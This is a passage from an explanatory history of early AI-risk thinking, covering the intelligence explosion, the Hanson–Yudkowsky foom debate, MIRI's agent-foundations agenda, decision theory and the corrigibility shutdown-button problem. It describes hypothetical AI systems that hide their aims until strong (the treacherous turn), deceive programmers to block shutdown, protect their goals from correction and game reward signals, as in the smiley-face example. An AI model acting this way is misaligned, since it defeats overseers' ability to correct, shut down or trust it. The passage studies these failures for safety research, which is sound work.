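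The conclusion also depends on a disputed ethical theory. Some philosophers hold that people have obligations only to those who exist or will exist, so it is no loss if possible people never come into being. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He compared this loss to the harm from poverty and disease and accepted that preventing extinction would not automatically take priority. If some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from settling space, they would also have a strong reason to want rapid progress.

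Bostrom had already defined existential risks and called for more research on them before *Astronomical Waste*, so that paper can't be the original source of his interest in extinction. High stakes alone didn't make AI the main worry either, since in 2002 he wanted superintelligence to arrive early to help people manage other dangers such as nanotechnology. To single out AI as a likely cause of permanent disaster, he needed a reason to think that one machine could escape human control completely.

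### The intelligence explosion

In a 1965 argument that Burden quotes, Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and humans would soon fall far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to lukeprog, von Neumann had come close to the idea in 1949, when he argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves.

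Good's argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop but does not establish how strong the loop would be. To illustrate the difference, suppose that a machine's intelligence, I, grows at a rate of k × I^n, where k is a positive constant.

- If n = 0, intelligence grows by the same amount every year.
- If n = 1, it grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time.
- If n = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so growth would become infinite within two years if no physical limit stopped it.
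- If n is below 0, improvements become harder to find faster than the machine becomes better at finding them, and growth slows down.

Nobody could measure n for a machine that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Hanson later disagreed mostly about which historical evidence could be used instead.

### Why the first attempt would have to succeed

Bostrom introduced three terms that connect an intelligence explosion to permanent disaster. An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI. In a *treacherous turn*, an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, then pursues its real goals once nobody can stop it.

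Earlier writers had described similar events before philosophers gave them these names, as lukeprog shows. Cade argued in 1966 that countries would have to hand their governments over to intelligent machines or be dominated by countries that did, until one authority ruled the Earth. Good, a statistician, warned in 1970 that people might not manage to switch an ultraintelligent machine off. When advising them on whom to appoint as its operators, it could choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, a program fakes its own death so that it can gain strength in secret.

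The reasoning runs as follows:

1. One AI improves itself so quickly that no rival can catch up, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It uses that advantage. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a choice between trading with others, worth 10 units of utility to the AI, and taking over the universe, worth 1,000.
3. It becomes a singleton and protects its goals, since keeping them helps it achieve them (an example of instrumental convergence). Nobody can correct them afterwards.
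4. Until it is strong enough, it behaves well, so tests on the weaker system reveal nothing wrong.

If all four steps hold, engineers get one attempt at the system that matters, with no earlier failures to learn from. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "a single misstep could be fatal" and that testing could not guarantee that an AI had the right values. Bostrom made the same point about existential risks in general: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." His earliest man-made example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not settle that question by experiment, so they relied on calculation. Anyone who thinks AI poses the same kind of problem has good reason to prefer theory to trial and error.

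The conclusion fails if any step fails. Rivals that keep pace with an AI could restrain it, and people would have a warning if an AI hid its aims badly. Bostrom's argument depended heavily on the AI having a large lead, since he thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would lose a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson, the economist, disputed the first step. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about it on *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in the abilities of a single AI. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be enormous and that some people should work on making it safe. But Hanson put the chance that one hand-written program would suddenly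 go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

Hanson expected rapid change. He counted four past occasions when growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern continued, another transition would come within about a century, take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled every week to a month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

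Hanson's main claim was that many firms would share the gains. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its own tools to make better tools and keeps them secret until it can take over most industries. The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. In 1962 he proposed that a team could use computers to improve its own work, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But his team did not become extraordinarily productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also copy one another, buy from one another and adopt common standards, which limits how far any one of them can pull ahead. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly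 than earlier innovations mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

Yudkowsky answered that none of these cases involved a system that could redesign its own mind. Evolution produced better animals but rarely changed how evolution works. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but their brains have the same basic design as those of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own program could improve its own ability to make improvements. He compared the effect to a worker pushing a wheelbarrow. If the worker moves at a constant speed, a graph of the wheelbarrow's position over time is a straight line, but if the speed grows in proportion to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve.

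He cited human evolution as evidence that the loop could be strong. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors, and each gain in intelligence did not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. Human brains also have obvious weaknesses, including nerve cells that run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors. He therefore saw no reason for progress to stall near the human level.

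Hanson found this unconvincing. He replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, usually producing steady exponential growth. An equation that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily yield growth to infinity. He also calculated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to increase its capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He expected an AI to need some years to reach the critical point, and he said his argument would still work if the jump took two years. Hanson objected that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought its builders might keep it secret for that long.

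Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could exchange what they learned. In 2008 researchers built these systems in many incompatible ways. Yudkowsky expected this to continue, which would keep each system's improvements from spreading to others. Hanson argued that new technologies usually start in many forms and later settle on a few standard ones, which makes sharing easy.

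Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about permanence as well as speed. Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to keep changing until it could protect its goals, when its values would "freeze (forever)". Hanson expected values to keep changing as they always had, and did not find this alarming. For example, he imagined that human minds copied onto computers would be only mildly upset by death, because many recent copies of them would survive. Yudkowsky asked what good a future could contain if hardly anyone in it shared one's values.

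Hanson also worried that the forecast would help make itself true. If enough groups believe that the first to develop a technology will win everything, they will stop cooperating and race. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with nanotechnology, but he thought a single discovery in AI could let one participant take over the world, whatever everyone else believed.

The debate is unusually direct evidence of how disciplines influenced the two writers, because both commented on that influence. Hanson had a background in physics and computing, but he said that he relied most on concepts from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky was surprised when Hanson suggested checking his theory against past growth rates. He had never thought of deriving numerical predictions, and wrote that "it seemed like something only an economist would try to do". He also admitted that farming had not crossed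 his mind when he listed major innovations. HeThought of history as a series of improvements in methods of search and design, whereas Hanson described it in terms of population and output.

Economics therefore supported both sides. Omohundro had used the theory of individual choice to predict that an AI would seek resources and protect itself, and Yudkowsky's 10-against-1,000 example uses the same theory. Hanson used the study of whole economies to argue that no single AI was likely to get the chance. At least one other economics writer agreed with him, predicting in an Econlib post that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The two approaches also overlapped in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where Yudkowsky restated his case as a question about the returns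 on reinvesting intelligence.

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the smaller predictions each had made and judged Hanson slightly more accurate. In Hanson's favor, AI developers had largely settled on one type of neural network, and an improvement in one system often helped others. Computing power also mattered far more than Yudkowsky had expected. In 2008 he had guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human's. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would progress faster than the simulation of individual human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. He was also right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand that Hanson considered promising. These results bear only indirectly on the main dispute, since Yudkowsky expected the jump to begin only after an AI could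 redesign itself.

In 2024, Hanson still put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Liron Shapira put it at about 50% (Liron, 2024, *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*). By then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had become the best-known defender of gradual progress. Others had developed arguments for catastrophe that don't require a sudden jump.

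### What cosmology contributed

Bostrom's work on extinction drew partly on the work of cosmologists. Carter devised the doomsday argument, and star counts made it possible to estimate the number of lives at stake. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate how often natural events destroy worlds like the Earth, correcting for the fact that only observers on surviving planets can make such an estimate. They concluded that such events happen less than once in a billion years. Their result covers natural disasters and the kinds of physical accidents that could also happen elsewhere in the universe, but not dangers from new human technology.

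The cosmologists Tegmark, Aguirre and Rees also helped found organisations that studied or funded work on AI risk, and having senior scientists involved made the subject more respectable. In 2014 Tegmark wrote a newspaper article about the dangers of advanced AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Hawking's fame brought it more attention than a LessWrong post could have attracted.

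A cosmologist's sense of scale could make someone care about extinction without making a sudden AI takeover seem likely. Rees shared the concern with humanity's long-term future, and in *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. But he worried more about engineered diseases than about AI, and in the same book he compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

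Cosmology and physics suggested some specific catastrophes, which Bostrom listed in 2002 as "physics disasters". A particle accelerator might trigger the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, or create a small black hole that swallows the Earth. These disasters don't involve AI, and the failure modes that the early thinkers attributed to AI have other origins. Good described the intelligence explosion without referring to the cosmos, and the treacherous turn depends on how an agent would reason about the people who control it. The closest to a cosmological failure mode is an AI that spreads through space and fills it with something worthless. But the bad goal and the drive for resources come from the theory of utility maximizers, and cosmology only determines how much could be lost.

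## How did agent foundations become the first technical research programme?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that engineers will get only one attempt at a superintelligent machine. If so, they need to understand it before they build it. Yet from about 2006 MIRI put most of its effort into outreach, running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and teaching courses in rationality. In 2013 it gave up most of this work to focus on mathematics. The programme that followed, *agent foundations*, studied idealized agents to make advanced AI understandable before anyone built it.

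### The turn to mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, thought that people solve very hard problems by moving from philosophy to math to engineering. His example in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (Muehlhauser, 2013) was the study of causes. For centuries philosophers argued about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes even without an experiment. Engineers then wrote programs that do this in seconds. Muehlhauser thought that each part of the problem of building a "Friendly AI" was somewhere on the same path.

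Muehlhauser gave the example of *superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that rational players should cooperate with others who reason as they do. Participants at a MIRI workshop had formalized it using programs that read each other's source code and decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about each other. But he warned that a translation into mathematics can leave something out. He thought some experts were wrong to believe that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which Hutter based AIXI, had completely solved the problem of learning from experience. He thought a similar mistake could be fatal in the design of a self-improving AI.

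MIRI (2013) gave its supporters more practical reasons for the change. FHI and CSER could use the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge for outreach. Research on strategy, such as forecasting how AI would develop, needed rare expertise and rested on assumptions that many academics did not share. But a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it matters for humanity's survival. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one mathematical result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI preferred mathematics to philosophy for similar reasons.

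These reasons concern what research MIRI could pay for and academics would notice, and none of them depends on how AI systems worked in 2013. Another reason on the list does involve personal background, since MIRI believed it had an advantage in this field because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop it. Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that the change had been MIRI's goal for roughly a decade, so the practical reasons may explain its timing better than its direction.

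After MIRI chose a mathematical agenda, it attracted mathematicians. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended its five workshops that year. Of the 15 with doctorates, nine had them in mathematics and four in computer science. The agenda therefore partly determined the researchers' academic backgrounds, as well as being shaped by them. Muehlhauser added that the leading researchers he approached complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough, which gave MIRI a reason to become even more mathematical. At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

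### The 2014 agenda

Nate Soares attended one of those workshops after teaching himself from textbooks that MIRI recommended, and he later became MIRI's executive director. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the new programme. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to give it good goals, and how to make it accept correction when its designers get something wrong.

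Soares and Fallenstein supported their case for theory with an experiment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, to design an oscillator, which is a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this design. They concluded that even extensive tests could not show that a far more capable system would behave well outside the tests, and that engineers would also need to know why it should.

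Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation determines the next, but a position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the ideal can judge whether a shortcut is good. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general. They accepted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of how they worked, but thought theory had to come first where mistakes could kill people.

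The agenda had six topics:

- *Realistic world-models*: AIXI observes a world that it is not part of, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict. Designers also have to connect its goals to its picture of that world. If they define diamond by its arrangement of atoms, the AI needs a way to find diamonds in a model based on quantum physics.
- *Decision theory*: how can an agent work out what would happen if it acted differently?
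- *Logical uncertainty*: how should an agent assign probabilities to facts that follow from what it already knows, but that it has no time to work out?
- *Vingean reflection*: how can an agent trust one that is smarter than itself? Soares and Fallenstein named the topic after Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict a smarter mind.
- *Error tolerance*: how can people build an AI that lets them correct it?
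- *Value specification*: how can an AI learn what people want? If its examples label happy people as good, it might learn to build simple puppets that look happy. It would need to notice what its examples leave unclear, and ask.

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics they could make progress on without an advanced AI to study. They also looked for problems that few people worked on, that mattered for safety in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They left out program verification, which uses proofs to check that software meets its specification, because many researchers already worked on it. A topic's absence is therefore weak evidence that they thought it unimportant.

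### Newcomb's problem

The decision theory part of the agenda grew out of a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if they predicted that the agent would take both.

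- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The agent does far better on average by taking only the opaque box. But under *causal decision theory*, the standard academic theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. Its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is there. An agent that follows the theory therefore takes both and usually gets $1,000.

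Predictors this good are rare in human life, but software is easier to predict because people can read its code or run a copy of it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI that meets an exact copy of itself. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the AI treats the probability p that its copy cooperates as fixed, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

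The problem also arises without a perfect copy. For example, an AI's programmers might predict its behaviour with 90% accuracy, then cooperate if they expect it to cooperate and defect if they expect it to defect. With the same payoffs, the AI would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 by cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by defecting. An AI that follows causal decision theory would still defect.

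Causal decision theory can also make an AI vulnerable to blackmail. Suppose a researcher can predict an AI's choices and has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an AI that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, but would not have released it if the AI were going to refuse.

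The main rival is *evidential decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. It recommends one box, but Soares and Fallenstein found a way to exploit it too. An AI that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows the truth, and can predict the AI, asks it for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. When the request arrives, paying would be good news because it would mean that there is no scandal, so the AI pays. But payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. The average losses of an AI that always pays when asked, and of one that never does, are:

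- Always pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Never pays: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

One promising idea was for an agent to choose a whole policy in advance instead of judging each action when the time comes. An agent that compares the two policies above will refuse to pay. However, it must still work out what would happen if its program gave an answer other than the one it actually gives. Changing the program's answer should also change the answer of an exact copy, but nobody had a rule for programs that are only similar.

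MIRI saw a safety problem here because a superintelligent system that made a bad decision at a critical moment could do enormous harm. Soares and Fallenstein also argued that people who cannot define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to build systems that look for it in practice. The link to catastrophe is indirect, since in these examples the AI mainly loses its own money. Many decision theorists also defend causal decision theory's answers and consider it rational to defect even against an exact copy of oneself.

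### Trust and logical uncertainty

The best-known problem in Vingean reflection was the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, because that would require it to be as smart as the successor. Instead, it has to prove that anything the successor proves is true, and therefore that anything the successor does is safe. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system of logic strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so a consistent AI cannot prove in general that reasoning as strong as its own is reliable. It can trust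 a successor that uses a weaker logic, but that successor would have to give its own successor a weaker logic still.

Logical uncertainty concerns more ordinary reasoning. Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, and a sensible person would give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. Standard probability theory requires the probability to be 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already determines the digit. The theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which is true of no real agent.

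MIRI made its clearest progress on how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Soares (2016) writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the work began with two separate methods. One kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so that claims that cannot both be true never had probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, which combines their advantages.

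Garrabrant and colleagues' method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability that the method assigns to the statement. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books that a reasoner with limited time can satisfy. They proved that the prices come to reflect many patterns in mathematical statements long before anyone proves the statements, and that the method avoids some of the paradoxes that arise when a system reasons about itself. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

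### The shutdown problem

Work on error tolerance focused on a small puzzle about an off switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. The paper asked what utility function would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

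Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 units of utility to the agent and its programmers will press the shutdown button half the time. The agent's incentive depends on the utility the designer assigns to being shut down.

| Utility of shutdown | If the agent leaves the button alone | If it prevents the press | If it causes the press | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 | 0 | Preventing the press |
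| 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 10 | 10 | Nothing in particular |
| 12 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 | 10 | 12 | Causing the press |

An agent with a shutdown utility of 0 will accept any cost below 5 to block the button, for example by deceiving its programmers. A shutdown utility of 12 may be just as dangerous, because the agent then prefers to be shut down. If it cannot reach the button itself, it can do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

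A value of 10 looks like the solution, but it works only while the task is worth exactly 10. If the agent has a stroke of luck that raises the task's value to 15, it again has a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had proposed a correction called *utility indifference*. Whenever someone presses the button, the agent receives an adjustment that makes the expected utility of being shut down equal to that of carrying on:

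Adjustment = expected utility if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown utility if someone does

Soares and colleagues proved that, with a version of this correction, an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up even a tiny amount of utility to change the chance of a press. But they also found that an agent that builds heavy machinery has no reason to put any effort into making the machinery obey the button, because the correction compensates the agent for any harm that follows from a failed shutdown.

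The second fault is that the agent can gain by making the button press depend on luck. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. Because the adjustment gives the agent 10 after tails too, it builds the arm. In a less artificial setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

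Soares and colleagues also found two simpler ideas inadequate. An agent penalized for deception would still look for tricks that its definition of deception does not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goal helps only if its method for resolving the uncertainty is right. An agent that learns what satisfies people might start drugging them and still resist shutdown, because it would not consider the drugging a mistake.

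They used the button as a small model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to attach one to a real machine. They also suggested that a solution might mean "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", although they did not know what could replace it. The framework made the failure easy to see but hard to fix, because a maximizer needs some utility for being shut down, and any fixed number can turn out too high or too low. Philosophers are still working on the puzzle. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, and argues that this need not lead them to manipulate people into shutting them down.

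### What outsiders thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation considering a large donation to MIRI, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's mathematics. Seven of the academics were professors of computer science. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei had discussed strategy with MIRI in October 2013. The reviewers examined recent work on logical uncertainty and self-reference, and Open Philanthropy published many of their comments in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

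The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addressed the Löbian obstacle. They wrote software that lets a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, reason about its own proofs up to any chosen number of levels. An external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But the reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself.

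An internal reviewer of the same paper doubted that problems of logical reflection would be serious for practical AI systems. The reviewer thought such systems would probably judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do, and that designers would probably not understand the systems' reasoning well enough to prove much about it. The reviewer still thought reasonable people could disagree. Another adviser expected AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped.

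Soares agreed with most of this. He did not expect advanced AI to be based on logic, and said MIRI used logic because mathematicians have no better tool for stating claims about what programs do. He saw two real disagreements with the advisers. He was more pessimistic than they were about making an AI safe without understanding its reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

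The harshest comment came from an external reviewer of one of the two papers that led to logical induction, who wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer advised taking part of this judgement with "a huge grain of salt", because they had only looked quickly at the researchers' other papers. They also objected that the algorithm's running time grew doubly exponentially, and that a user who stopped it early could not tell how close its answer was to the final one. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress. He added that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit standard methods, and that its best results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

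An adviser who reviewed the same paper suggested a different kind of research, similar to recent work on Q-learning. This popular reinforcement learning method tends to overestimate how good situations are, and researchers had found a correction that also improved performance. Soares thought such work was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. His reply shows that MIRI divided the labour deliberately, but not that its staff could have done the other work equally well.

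Soares had written down his predictions before the reviews. He gave the paper that drew the harsh comment a 60% chance of a lukewarm verdict from an external reviewer, and a 20% chance each of a good and a bad one. He expected reviewers to find the mathematics correct but its purpose unclear, which is close to what happened. For the other paper that led to logical induction, he said he would be surprised if anyone called its result incorrect, but one reviewer found several problems in the proofs. MIRI then published clarifications.

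Open Philanthropy concluded that the work it had reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's staff had very little practical experience with machine learning, apart from Jessica Taylor, a recent hire.

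Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had considered up to $1.5 million a year, but the grant was still MIRI's largest to date (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others took an interest, and it wanted to support a variety of approaches. It was also unsure of its own judgement because so few people were qualified to assess the work.

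### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda during the review. In 2017 he published his own assessment of the part called "highly reliable agent design", which includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. He reconstructed the case for it as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people may be unable to intervene.
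2. If designers have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers therefore need such an account first.

Dewey agreed that a powerful AI would be very worrying if nobody had good reason to believe it was safe, but he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide that reason. He knew of no case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but it had not been used to predict or fix such problems.

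He thought that if the research matured, it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, assuming others did little alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, partly because this suited existing methods. He also expected some failures to appear early enough for researchers to learn from them, though he accepted that a treacherous turn might not.

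Dewey took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the programme, but he noticed that the same argument would count against MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory, which he believed had significantly advanced the field even though few professional philosophers supported it. He blamed the philosophers' lack of support on poor communication. He was less willing to excuse the AI researchers' lack of interest this way, because the advisers he trusted most had understood the papers and still thought other research more useful.

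In reply, Soares softened the third step. He expected most design flaws to produce an AI that did not work or had obvious faults. He worried about early choices that look minor but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result.

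Soares also explained that MIRI did not usually choose a problem to match a particular failure mode. It worked on logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons about the world will face it, and he hoped that understanding such reasoning would help prevent many failures at once, including deception and goals that diverge from the designers' intentions as a system grows more capable. The programme is therefore hard to judge by whether any one predicted failure occurs, and MIRI's theorems, unlike Omohundro's drives, were mostly not predictions about what AI systems would do.

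Despite his doubts, Dewey wanted the research to continue at about its existing scale, because few others would fund it and it might prove more important than it seemed. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. Technical research remained MIRI's main work until 2024, when it turned to policy and communications.

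## Did the early thinkers foresee failures of learned systems?

Yudkowsky argued for years with people who hoped to make AI safe by training it, so critics who say the early thinkers ignored learning systems altogether are wrong about him. He described several failures that machine learning researchers now study, but in those years neither he nor MIRI tested them on working systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's mathematics would help if deep learning led to advanced AI.

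### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard worked on computer visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected the idea of controlling robots with fixed laws like those in Isaac Asimov's stories. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed two stages of training instead:

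1. Train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewards their behaviour and unhappiness discourages it.

RLHF has a similar structure to Hibbard's plan. Developers usually train one model to predict people's judgements, then use its predictions as the reward for another. Hibbard saw a danger in his own plan. If designers reduced a machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, the machine might learn to let unhappy people die.

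Yudkowsky used the plan as a warning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. He classed it as a technical failure, in which a program does not work the way its makers think it does. In a passage Hibbard (2006) quotes in *Reply to AIRisk*, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces made of molecules.

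Hibbard called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person, a distinction that existing networks could already learn.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as someone intended. Any computer can tell two photographs apart, because they are different strings of ones and zeros. But nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example of happiness, as Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out in *Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard. The category depends on what the person who labelled the examples had in mind, which the machine has to guess from the labels.

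Many different rules can fit the same labelled examples. A black-and-white image of two pixels by two has 4 pixels, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to divide them into "smile" and "not a smile". If someone labels 10 of the images, 6 remain, and 2^6 = 64 of those divisions still agree with every label. In *Magical Categories*, an essay from August 2008, Yudkowsky calculated that there are 2^65,536 possible images of 256 pixels by 256. No set of examples can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The division a machine learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its learning method to favour some rules over others. More computing power does not make that bias match the programmer's intentions.

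Yudkowsky also had an objection that applies even if the machine learns exactly what people mean by a smile. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can force people's faces into a permanent smile. By then Hibbard had abandoned the idea of building in permanent values. In a 2004 paper he proposed that human expressions of agreement should keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then make tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

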